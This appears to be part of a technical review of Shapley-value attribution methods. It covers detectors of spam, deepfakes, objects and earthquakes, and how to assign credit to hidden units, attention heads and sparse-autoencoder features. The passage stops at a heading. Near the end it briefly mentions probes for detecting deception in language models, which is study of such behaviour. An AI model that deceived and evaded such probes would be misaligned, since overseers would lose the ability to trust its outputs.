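Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained three open language models to label emails as spam or legitimate. They trained one version of each model only on the Enron corpus, about 33,700 emails from the early 2000s, and another on Enron plus the more varied SpamAssassin corpus and a collection of phishing emails from around 2020. The table gives F1 scores, which balance false alarms against misses and equal 1 for a perfect detector.

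| Model | Enron test, untrained | Enron test, trained on Enron | Combined test, untrained | Combined test, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

Bobe and colleagues conclude that Gemma benefits from diverse data and that Llama fails to generalise. But their main results give each trained version's scores only on emails from its own training sources. They omit the Enron-trained models' scores on the other two collections, which would measure transfer directly.

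They then used SHAP to explain individual decisions of the Gemma model trained on all three sources. The players were tokens (words or parts of words), and the value of a coalition was the model's probability of "spam" given only the tokens in that coalition. The formula does not specify whether the missing tokens are deleted or replaced.

An email has too many tokens for an exact calculation, so they used a method that arranges tokens in a hierarchy and divides the score among large groups before dividing it within them. The results are Owen values, which are related to Shapley values but depend on the grouping. In the earlier example, where a score of 6 needs all three cues, each cue's share was 2. Pairing two of the cues changes the shares to 3 for the unpaired cue and 1.5 for each of the others. A positive share is evidence for spam in the paper's formula, but evidence for "legitimate"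 in its discussion of the examples.

In one example, the model wrongly labelled a SearchSecurity newsletter as legitimate. "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the score towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". In two scam emails that the dataset had mislabelled as legitimate, words such as "MONEY" and "transaction" pushed the model towards the correct answer. Bobe and colleagues infer that the model had learned to treat the formal style of the Enron emails as a sign of legitimacy.

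That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a few hand-picked emails can't establish it. Rewriting spam in a formal style, or removing the highlighted words and checking the score, could have tested it. The Enron explanation is also doubtful because this model had trained on SpamAssassin too, and elsewhere the paper describes the Enron corpus as full of jokes and chain letters.

Their audit of the labels points to another possible cause. The same Gemma model made confident predictions that contradicted the labels of 9,834 out of 54,743 emails (18%), including 22% of the recent phishing collection and 17% of Enron. Bobe and colleagues treat these as possible labelling errors that people still need to check. The 18% is hard to reconcile with the model's reported accuracy of 91%, since it means the model can be at most 82% accurate on those emails. The test set would need a very different mix of sources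 to explain the gap.

They recommend filtering the training data but do not report retraining a model on filtered data, so the attributions gave a plausible diagnosis but no demonstrated improvement in the detector.

### Patches of a forged face

Researchers have tested explanations of image detectors more rigorously. In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection*, Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues (2024) compared five explanation methods on one detector of manipulated faces, using 1,270 images for each of four types of manipulation. For SHAP, they heavily blurred the parts of a face that were treated as absent.

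The test divides each image into about 50 segments and selects the three that an explanation rates highest. A program then adds faint noise to those segments, adjusting it step by step to make the detector classify the image as real. If those segments matter most to the detector, its accuracy should fall sharply.

Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025) repeated the test with a different baseline in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*. They added faint noise to the whole image to try to make the detector classify it as real, then replaced the absent parts of the original with parts of this altered copy. The copy looks almost identical to the original, which avoids the unnatural inputs that blurring creates. The table gives the detector's accuracy after the attack, averaged over the four types of manipulation. Before any attack, its accuracy was 0.97.

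| Method | Usual replacement | Parts of the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| SOBOL | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.62 | not applicable |
| RISE | 0.64 | 0.64 |

LIME ranked first both times, while SHAP moved from third to second. Changing only the baseline improved SHAP by more than its original gap to LIME, so rankings of methods depend partly on the baselines used.

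The test may also favor the new baseline, because both use the same technique to find noise that fools the detector. Tsigos and colleagues reply that the noise covers the whole image in the baseline and only a few segments in the test. Even so, the new shares show only where faint noise would change the detector's verdict, which need not be where the forger changed the face.

LIME had an advantage in the 2024 test because it rated the test's segments directly, whereas the researchers had to average the other methods' maps over them. Tsigos and colleagues also applied an older test to a smaller sample, explaining the genuine version of each picture and then attacking the same regions of the fake. In that test, LIME fell to last place for one type of manipulation, while SHAP came first for one type and second for the other three.

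Other studies tested whether a map looks sensible. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark signs of AI generation in 52 fake pictures, then compared the marks with maps from 16 explanation methods. SHAP's maps differed markedly from most of the others. The maps agreed less with people's marks on images from DALL-E 2, an older generator that leaves more obvious flaws, which suggests that the detectors did not rely on the flaws people noticed. The researchers measured only agreement with people and treated the methods' faithfulness as already established, but the tests of SHAP on other models give little support for that.

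*Seeing Through the Blur* (2025) uses SHAP to argue that a fake-image detector using ordinary colour images relies on the background, while one using maps of optical blur relies on the manipulated face. It supports this with a score for how well the SHAP values align with differences in blur. The score shows that the second detector's explanation is plausible, but masking the face and the background in turn would test the claim directly.

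### A cue spread over the whole picture

One image study corrected a shortcut and improved its detector on new photographs, but it did not find the shortcut with an attribution. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews. Their genuine photographs were WebP files and their fakes were JPEGs. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.09 for random guessing on their data.

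The first detector scored 0.9999 on products it had not seen in training. Converting the fake test images to WebP lowered its score to 0.7254, because it had mostly learned to recognise the file format.

The first repair was to convert the fakes in the training data to WebP as well. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on converted files but caught only 24.7% of fakes in their original format, because it had learned to recognise traces of that conversion. Passing both classes through the same final conversion, with the rest of the detector unchanged, raised the score on original files from 0.680 to 0.892. Some of the shortcut remained, since changing how a file was compressed could still change the decision for 33% of images.

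A map of patches is poorly suited to finding a cue that is spread evenly across an image, such as compression. Suppose compression adds 6 to a detector's score and leaves the same trace in each of 100 patches. If the detector adds up these traces, each patch gets a share of 0.06. The shares sum to the correct total, but the map is uniform and doesn't identify compression as the cause. An analyst could make compression a player by scoring each picture with and without a change of format, but would first have to suspect that compression matters.

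Kuturin and colleagues also tested 17 attribution maps, not including SHAP, by blurring the regions each one rated highest. On the detector from the first repair, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, they found no map that beat a random one. On the final detector, 12 maps beat the random one for edited photographs and 8 did for fully generated images. Hiding one region at a time was among the best methods. Integrated Gradients, the closest relative of SHAP in the test, also beat the random map on both sets, but no variant of Grad-CAM did. The advantage of Integrated Gradients was about two thirds that of hiding one region at a time.

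*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the detector. Across 20 generators of fakes, the faithfulness of Grad-CAM maps correlated at 0.94 with the detector's ability to recognise each generator's output. The maps are therefore least reliable where the detector fails, which makes them harder to use for diagnosing failures on new generators.

#### Dividing a loss of performance

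The players don't have to be parts of an image. *TwinD* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a detector's loss of performance on a new dataset between its genuine images and its fakes. The value is the AUROC, the probability that a random fake gets a higher fake score than a random genuine image. There are only four combinations, which makes an exact calculation easy:

| | Old fakes | New fakes |
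|---|---|---|
| Old genuine images | *a* = 0.99 | *c* = 0.90 |
| New genuine images | *b* = 0.80 | *d* = 0.75 |

With these invented numbers, performance falls by 0.24. Genuine images account for ½[(*b* − *a*) + (*d* − *c*)] = −0.17 of this change, and fakes for ½[(*c* − *a*) + (*d* − *b*)] = −0.07. Most of the loss comes from genuine images that the detector rates as suspicious, so a developer should look first at how the new photographs differ from the old ones. The baseline is the old dataset and every combination consists of real files, so the calculation creates no unnatural inputs.

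### One box among many

An object detector locates objects in an image and classifies them. YOLOv5, a widely used example, predicts many candidate boxes for each image. Each candidate has a position, a width and height, a score for containing any object, and a score for each class. A final step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it heavily.

Box coordinates are poor values for a Shapley game. If hiding a patch moves the left edge of a box from pixel 120 to pixel 100, the patch contributed +20 to that coordinate, but that shift is not evidence for or against an object. Coordinates and class scores also have different units, so adding them is meaningless. One solution is to define the value as the similarity between the original box and the boxes the detector finds in the altered image.

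The deletion step also makes a patch's share depend on which box the analyst tracks. Suppose two heavily overlapping boxes around the same car score 0.81 and 0.80, so the detector keeps only the first. Hiding a patch lowers the first box's score to 0.79, and the detector now keeps the second instead. The detector still finds the car, but the score drops from 0.81 to zero if the analyst tracks the first box, and by only 0.01 if the analyst tracks whichever box remains around the car.

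DetDSHAP, which Hogan and Aouf (2025) developed for drones, avoids the deletion step by working backwards from the candidates. The user specifies a target box, which can also mark an object that the detector missed. The method keeps every candidate whose overlap with the target is at least 70% of their combined area and sets the others to zero. It then passes contributions back through the network using the rules of Deep SHAP and uses a background set for the baseline. To explain a class, it also sets the object score and the score for that class to one. For a motorcyclist, this gave separate maps for the rider and the motorcycle.

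For the last layers, Hogan and Aouf added a rule that treats positive and negative outputs differently, because box coordinates can be negative offsets. They adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that also passes contributions backwards. The axioms behind Shapley values do not justify this rule, so DetDSHAP's maps at best approximate Shapley values.

In the first of two tests, Hogan and Aouf drew an outline around each map's highest-rated pixels and measured its overlap with the object's true outline. An LRP method did better overall, but DetDSHAP held up better when the detector was unsure. As in the pointing game, a map scores well if it covers the object, whether or not the detector relied on the object.

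The second test used DetDSHAP's contributions for the network's filters, which are groups of hidden units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. In repeated rounds, the filters with the smallest contributions were removed and the rest retrained. The table gives mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality with a maximum of 100.

| Test data | Parameters removed | Precision before | Precision after |
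|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in their own driving data | 81% | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| VisDrone, ten classes | 48% | 23.1 | 22.1 |
| COCO, 80 classes | 69% | 44.1 | 39.1 |

Choosing filters by LRP instead gave worse results over most of the range. The smaller COCO network needed more computation per image than a ready-made small version of YOLOv5, but it had fewer parameters and performed better. The detectors became smaller, which is useful in practice, but not more accurate.

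Hogan and Aouf conclude that DetDSHAP assigns causal information correctly, but their results support only the weaker claim that it can identify filters the network can do without after retraining. Each round of removal included ten passes through the training data, and the final networks received 200 more, so the remaining filters could have changed to compensate for those removed. To test the pixel maps, Hogan and Aouf would have to hide the highlighted pixels and check whether the predicted box disappears.

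### Sensor channels and a decision rule

An analyst can also use the shares to make the decision. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (Abdullin, Anikiev and Bin Waheed, 2025) did this with PhaseNet, a network that detects small earthquakes by looking for P waves and the slower S waves. The players were a sensor's three channels, which record vertical, north–south and east–west motion. Zeros replaced any channel left out of a coalition. Three players form only eight coalitions, so the Shapley values were exact for that baseline.

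The vertical channel contributed most to detecting P waves and the horizontal channels to detecting S waves, as geophysics predicts. Abdullin and colleagues then calculated six shares for each 30-second recording, three for the P-wave probability and three for the S-wave probability. They accepted a detection only if the average size of the six shares exceeded a threshold, which they set using 100 recordings. On 9,000 other recordings from the same site, this rule raised the F1 score from 0.97 to 0.98. It was also more robust to added noise.

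This is a real improvement on unseen recordings, but it may not come from the Shapley explanation. The three shares for each wave add up to its probability minus the probability for an input of zeros, which is the same for every recording. If all six shares are positive, their average is therefore the sum of the two probabilities minus a constant, all divided by six. The original rule used only the larger of the two probabilities, so the gain could come from combining evidence from both waves. Comparing the new rule with a threshold on the sum of the two probabilities would show whether the Shapley calculation adds anything.

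## How to attribute a score to hidden units

Hogan and Aouf used their method to assign contributions to pixels and to an object detector's filters, which are hidden units. Dividing a score among hidden units uses the same formula as dividing it among words or patches, but the analyst has to define the game differently, and several definitions are possible.

### Three questions about one unit

People who call a hidden unit "important" may be answering any of three questions, each of which defines a game with its own players and value function. In each game, the analyst subtracts the value of the empty coalition, as with input features.

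| Question | Players | Value of a coalition |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the unit contribute to this score? | Hidden units | The recording's score when only these units keep their activations |
| What made the unit active? | Input features | The unit's activation when only these features are present |
| How much does the unit matter to performance? | Hidden units | Accuracy or another measure over a dataset when only these units work |

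The answers can differ completely. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 for every recording, genuine or fake, and the next layer multiplies it by 3. Compared with a baseline activation of zero, the unit contributes +3 to every score. Its activation can't be attributed to any input feature, because it never changes. Removing the unit lowers every score by 3 and keeps their order the same, so the equal error rate doesn't change either.

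Any method for input features can also explain why a hidden unit was active if the analyst treats the unit's activation as the model's output. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) uses a smaller version of this game, which divides a unit's activation among its direct inputs. The result doesn't show whether the activation affected the score.

The value function must also come from the network that the analyst wants to explain. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) computes SHAP values for parts of a language model, but its value function is the output of a separate logistic regression that predicts whether the language model's answer is correct. The SHAP values therefore explain the logistic regression rather than the language model.

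### Cutting the network at a layer

The simplest way to divide a score among hidden units is to split the network in two. Let *h*(*x*) be the activations of one layer and *g* the rest of the network, so that *f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the recording through the network as far as the chosen layer and store the activations.
2. Do the same for the baseline or for each background recording.
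3. Treat *g* as the model and the stored activations as its input features, and apply any estimator.

SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet*, an example in the software's documentation, attributes the scores of VGG16, an image classifier, to a hidden layer. It treats the input to the seventh layer as the features, passes the background images through the earlier layers, and estimates each feature's share of the score with GradientSHAP, using 200 random draws by default. According to the documentation, a layer closer to the output is easier to explain than the original image. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) calls this approach "Layer SHAP".

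The calculation is simple for the outputs of the last hidden layer. The speech detector described at the start condenses each recording into 160 numbers, and its score is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. Each number's share is its weight times its change from the baseline, with any of the estimators. For earlier layers, *g* is non-linear, so the estimators can disagree.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, avoid cutting the network. They start from Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from a baseline *b* to the input *x*. A feature affects the score through the hidden units, so the chain rule of calculus splits its effect into one part for each unit in a layer. The conductance of a unit *y* is the sum of the parts that pass through it:

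Cond(*y*) = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂*f*/∂*y*) (∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ) d*t*

The sum is over the input features, and the derivatives are evaluated at the point *b* + *t*(*x* − *b*). The term for feature *i* measures how much of that feature's effect on the score passes through the unit.

Researchers had often used simpler measures, such as the unit's activation multiplied by the derivative of the score. Another, internal influence, averages that derivative along the line but leaves out how far the activation moves. The next table compares them on three tiny networks adapted from the paper's examples. Each network has a baseline of zero and only one hidden unit, so the unit should receive the whole change in output.

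| Unit and output | Input | Change in output | Activation × derivative | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* = 2*x*, output min(*y*, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *y* = *x*, output ReLU(*y* − 1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| *y* = −*x*, output *y* | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the first network, the output has already reached its maximum, so its derivative with respect to the unit is zero even though the unit produced the entire output. In the last network, internal influence has the wrong sign.

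Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs and an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each photograph, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time. The drop in score correlated at 0.79 with conductance, 0.49 with internal influence and 0.07 with activation. Activation times derivative had the highest correlation, at 0.92. However, the researchers point out that removing one filter at a time is much like taking a derivative, which favours that measure. When they removed several of these filters together, an average of 3.7 was enough to change the classifier's prediction. Removing the top ten by internal influence changed it for only five photographs. In a network that judges the sentiment of reviews, many more filters were influential for each input.

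#### A path through the hidden layer

Conductance was slow to compute until Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the formula. Their proof has three steps:

1. On a straight line from *b* to *x*, the difference *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ is the rate at which feature *i* changes with *t*.
2. Moving the sum inside the integral therefore gives, for each point on the line, ∂*f*/∂*y* times the sum of (d*x*ᵢ/d*t*)(∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ).
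3. By the chain rule, that sum is d*y*/d*t*, the rate at which the unit's own activation changes.

The result no longer contains the input features:

Cond(*y*) = ∫₀¹ (∂*f*/∂*y*) (d*y*/d*t*) d*t*

A program can pick points along the line, multiply the derivative at each one by the change in the unit's activation since the previous point, and add up the products. This takes about as long as ordinary Integrated Gradients.

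The formula also shows how conductance differs from cutting the network and applying Integrated Gradients to *g*. The cut version follows a straight line between two sets of activations, while conductance follows the path the activations actually take as the input changes, which is usually curved. For example, a network might have one input *x*, two hidden units *h*₁ = *x* and *h*₂ = ReLU(*x* − 1), and the output ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1). The input 2 produces the activations (2, 1), and the baseline 0 produces (0, 0).

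| Method | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, exact Shapley value | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Cut, Integrated Gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Conductance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |

The output stays at zero until *x* reaches 1, and from there both activations rise at the same rate, so conductance gives them equal shares. The Shapley value uses the combinations (2, 0) and (0, 1), which no input to this network can produce. No input can produce the activations between the two ends of the straight line either. Conductance uses only activations that some input produces, although an input halfway between a baseline and a recording may be unnatural.

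Shrikumar and Kundaje had helped develop DeepLIFT, and the paper also applies it to hidden units. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the researchers reset the 10% of a layer's units that had moved furthest from the baseline and compared the actual change in output with the sum of those units' shares. DeepLIFT's average error was 8% lower than conductance's in one layer and 43% lower in the next, and it ran in 15 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance. With the rescale rule alone, the errors were almost the same as for conductance, so the gain in accuracy came from the RevealCancel rule.

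### When every layer adds up to the same total

The conductances of a whole layer add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). Shares from a cut network have the same total under three conditions:

- Every path from the input to the output passes through the layer.
- Absent units take the activations that the baseline recording produces.
- The attribution method satisfies efficiency.

The second condition fails if an analyst sets absent units to zero, because even a blank recording usually activates some units. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(*x* + 1) and the output is twice its activation. The output is 8 for an input of 3 and 2 for an input of 0, so the total to attribute is 6. Setting the unit itself to zero would reduce the output to 0, making the total 8.

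Many modern networks do not meet the first condition. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each block of layers adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The rest of the stream bypasses the units inside that block, so their shares leave out its contribution to the score.

Each layer's shares divide up the same score, as the shares at each stage of a chain do under the generalised rescale rule. The layers are therefore not independent sources of the score, and adding up the shares of ten layers counts it ten times. *Shapley Flow* (2020) assigns credit to the connections in a graph instead of the nodes. It was designed for causal relationships among input variables, but it has a useful requirement that a connection shared by two cuts through the graph must get the same credit from both. Otherwise, describing part of a model in more detail could change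 the credit elsewhere even though the model is the same.

### Neuron Shapley and its successors

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) addressed the third question, how important a unit is to performance. They objected that treating one layer's units as input features misses their interactions with units in other layers. They therefore used all 17,216 filters before the final layer of Inception-v3, an image classifier, as the players, and the classifier's accuracy as the value. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, without retraining the network.

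The number of coalitions is far too large for an exact calculation, so they sampled:

1. Start with the full network and remove the filters one at a time in random order.
2. Credit each filter with the drop in accuracy when it is removed.
3. Once accuracy falls below a set threshold, treat the remaining contributions in that order as zero.
4. Repeat with new orders, keeping a confidence interval for each filter. Continue to sample only the filters that might or might not belong in the top 100.

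In a smaller network, the selective sampling in step 4 cut the number of samples from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters. Stopping early reduced the number by roughly another factor of ten.

Removing the ten filters with the largest shares lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Reducing accuracy to chance took twice as many filters when they were chosen by conductance. This comparison favours Neuron Shapley, because its value function measures how removing filters affects accuracy, whereas conductance divides individual scores among units.

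Ghorbani and Zou also used the method to repair networks. A network that classified gender from photographs was right for only 54.7% of Black women. Removing the filters with the most negative shares raised this to 81.9%, and accuracy over all groups rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. They also removed 16 filters that made Inception-v3 vulnerable to an attack that used deliberately altered images. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but they acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack.

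A more recent program extends the approach to outputs with many parts, such as all the pixels of a generated picture. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers of eight "experts" each. Experts are sub-networks, and the model uses two per layer for each token. The 256 experts were the players, and sampling 1,000 orders of them took almost nine days on one GPU.

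Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer had little effect. On school mathematics problems, where the model was about 65% accurate, removing the 70 experts with the smallest arithmetic shares lowered accuracy by 14%, and removing the 40 with the largest reduced it to zero. Dixit and colleagues note that individual shares cannot show whether two units are redundant, and that the method identifies what a unit contributes but not how.

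Training partly determines how concentrated the shares are. Dixit and colleagues removed the top 40 of 200 hidden units from small networks that classify digits. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in networks trained without one.

A unit's importance also depends on the dataset. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports an intervention on attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions. The intervention lowered accuracy by an average of 0.6% on data like the training set but had substantial effects on new kinds of data. The two effects correlated at only 0.24. A unit that seems unnecessary on familiar recordings may therefore matter for detecting fakes from a new generator.

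### Units in successive layers

When the units of every layer are players in one game, some players determine the activations of others. This difficulty does not arise when the players are input features. Suppose unit *h* copies the input, unit *k* copies *h*, and the output copies *k*. The input is 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Game | *h* | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| A separate game for each layer | 1 | 1 |
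| One game, present units recompute their activations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One game, present units keep their recorded activations | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, *k* is useless without *h*, so the two units split the credit. In the last row, *k* keeps its recorded value of 1 even when *h* is absent, so *h* adds nothing. Neuron Shapley uses the version in which units recompute their activations. Under that rule, inserting another unit that merely copies its input would reduce each share to a third, although the network would compute the same function. Comparing shares across layers is therefore risky, since units in a long chain can each receive a small share just because the chain is long.

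### What replaces a removed unit

A hidden unit always has some activation, so removing it means replacing its value. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) points out that fixing a unit at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the constants that the next layer adds. The usual replacements are:

- zero
- the unit's mean activation over a dataset
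- its activation for another, randomly chosen input
- its activation for a counterfactual input, which differs from the original only in the information under study
- the constant that harms the model's performance least

Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last of these in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that the unit carried about the input, and only this harm measures the unit's importance. Spoofing inserts false information, which may conflict with the information in other units and produce activations that the network never had in training.

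They compared the replacements on a simple task for GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each prompt mentions two people and says that one gave something away, and the model has to name the recipient. The players were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the larger blocks that process each position separately. The table shows how well each replacement's ranking of these components agreed with the counterfactual ranking. The last column gives the harm done by the best constant as a percentage of the harm done by each replacement, for the median component.

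| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Harm from best constant, relative to this replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33% |
| Another input's value | 0.828 | 18% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, setting the activation to zero did about nine times as much harm as setting it to the best constant. Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing, since neither constant contains any information about the input. Their remedy, using the best constant, is more complicated in a Shapley calculation because the best constant for one unit may depend on which other units are absent.

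No replacement value is best for every network. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that replacing activations with zero is too harsh for a transformer, because later layers depend on information that even an irrelevant component normally writes to the residual stream. But the 2018 study of cumulative ablation found that zero works better than the mean in networks trained with dropout, which randomly sets units to zero during training. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), researchers often don't explicitly state the replacement, performance measure or reference data they use.

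### Combinations that never occur

Replacement values that are each realistic on their own may be unrealistic in combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius *r*. One input's activations lie at the rightmost point of the circle and another's at the top. Combining the first unit's activation from the first input with the second unit's activation from the second gives a point *r*√2 from the centre, outside the circle. They extend the argument to every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the units' axes. Coalitions combine activations in the same way, taking some from a recording and the rest from a baseline.

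Grant and colleagues consider such activations harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore the difference. They are misleading if they switch on a path that is dormant for all real inputs. Suppose two units have equal activations on all real recordings, and the score is *h*₁ + 10 × ReLU(*h*₂ − *h*₁). The second term is then zero on every real recording, so the score is *h*₁. For activations of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the coalition containing only *h*₂ scores 10. The Shapley values are −4 for *h*₁ and 5 for *h*₂, and both are mostly due to the second term, which never affects a real decision.

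As with impossible inputs, such shares can warn developers of a weakness, but they explain a single disputed recording poorly.

### Rotating the layer

The shares also depend on the coordinates that describe a layer's activations. Suppose the score is *f* = *h*₁ + *h*₂, the activations are (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Each unit gets a share of 1. Now rotate the layer by 45 degrees, which replaces the two units with

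*u*₁ = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/√2

The same activations are now (√2, 0). If the next layer computes √2 × *u*₁, the score is still *h*₁ + *h*₂ for every input, but *u*₁ gets a share of 2 and *u*₂ gets 0. Both sets of shares satisfy Shapley's axioms, since the axioms apply only after the analyst has chosen the players.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains that a hidden layer can always be rotated without changing the output if the network has no non-linear functions, because the next layer can reverse the rotation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) rotates a layer of three units so that one new direction has no effect on the output and another has the same value for every input, although changing that value would change the output.

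An activation function such as ReLU gives a reason to prefer the original units. It acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activations before applying it gives a different result from rotating them afterwards. Researchers therefore call the original axes a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reserves the word "neuron" for units in such a basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the idea by training networks with unusual activation functions that favour other directions, and the activations clustered around those directions instead.

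*Toy Models of Superposition* warns that a privileged basis does not guarantee that each neuron represents one thing. Not every part of a network has a privileged basis, either. A transformer's residual stream, for example, is a sum with no non-linear function applied to each unit, so there is little justification for dividing a score among its individual coordinates.

### Which units to use as players

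Channels are the natural players in a convolutional network. A channel is the set of one filter's outputs at every position in an image or moment in a recording. Treating each channel as one player greatly reduces the number of players and gives a share of the score to the pattern the filter detects rather than to one place where it appeared. Dhamdhere and colleagues sum conductances over a channel for this reason.

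Attention heads are larger units with a clear role in a transformer's design. According to *From Concepts to Components* (2025), researchers have studied them less than neurons. Within each head, queries and keys determine which positions it draws on, and values determine what it takes from them. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats these three parts as the players, each carrying information from either the original prompt or a contrasting one. Three players form only eight coalitions, so the exact Shapley values are easy to compute. They add up to the difference in score between when all three parts carry the original information and when none do.

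Attention heads are easy to remove incorrectly. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) examined an existing program that set a slice of the attention block's output to zero. By then the block has mixed the outputs of all its heads, so the slice does not belong to one head. The effects of removing each head correctly, before the mixing, had a correlation of only 0.057 with the program's results, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The five heads that Huang identified with the correct method had an average effect of 0.412 on the log-probability of the right answer in new examples, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five. However, the experiments did not establish that these heads were specific to the task.

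Neurons are the smallest of these units, and they are real parts of the network. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns. According to *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), many researchers moved to other units for this reason. When such a neuron receives a large share of the score, the share does not show which of its patterns raised the score.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this. They are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active for any input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Another language model wrote an explanation of each one and used it to predict further activations. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons, and the features were also more specific.

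Autoencoder features have drawbacks as players. Their sum does not reproduce the original activations exactly, so the reconstruction error must also be a player for the shares to add up to the score. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, the features also depend heavily on the data used to train the autoencoder. Two analysts with different autoencoders could therefore explain the same score with different players.

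Neurons may also be better units for attribution than their reputation suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how few units Llama 3.1 8B needs to match a verb to a singular or plural subject when all other units are set to their mean activations. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the model's MLPs (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately), which are not in a privileged basis. Using the activations inside the MLPs, just after the non-linear function, made the necessary sets about 100 times smaller. With a better attribution method than Integrated Gradients, around 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, matching the sparsity of autoencoder features.

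This result is compatible with *Scaling Monosemanticity*, because a short list of neurons can account for a behaviour even if each neuron is harder to interpret than a feature would be. Subject-verb agreement is also a narrow test, and Arora, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete set still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. But the result removes one argument for autoencoders, and using neurons requires no second network and introduces no error term.

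Developers can also train networks whose neurons are easier to interpret, though this doesn't help with a detector already in use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network that keeps only its strongest activations. A language model's descriptions of 100 random neurons in that network predicted with an accuracy of 0.866 whether the neurons would be active, compared with about 0.61 for an ordinary network of similar quality and 0.5 for guessing.

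Some recent work ranks the units without dividing the score among them. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka attribution* that a full account of *n* interacting components would require 2ⁿ runs. Their method instead learns to rank components so that keeping only the top ones preserves the model's behaviour, however many are kept. It leads a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry, and it also works for neurons, attention heads and autoencoder features. A ranking may be enough for an engineer who wants to know which units to keep, but it does not show an examiner how many points of a disputed score came from each unit. The method also learns one ranking for a whole dataset rather than for a single recording.

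## Hidden-layer attribution in detectors and probes

Few published studies apply attribution to the hidden layers of working detectors. Some divide a detector's own score among its hidden activations. Others explain an extra classifier that takes the activations as input, such as a probe for deception in a language model. An extra classifier is easier to explain, but the explanation may reveal little about the network that produced the activations.

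### Three speech detectors

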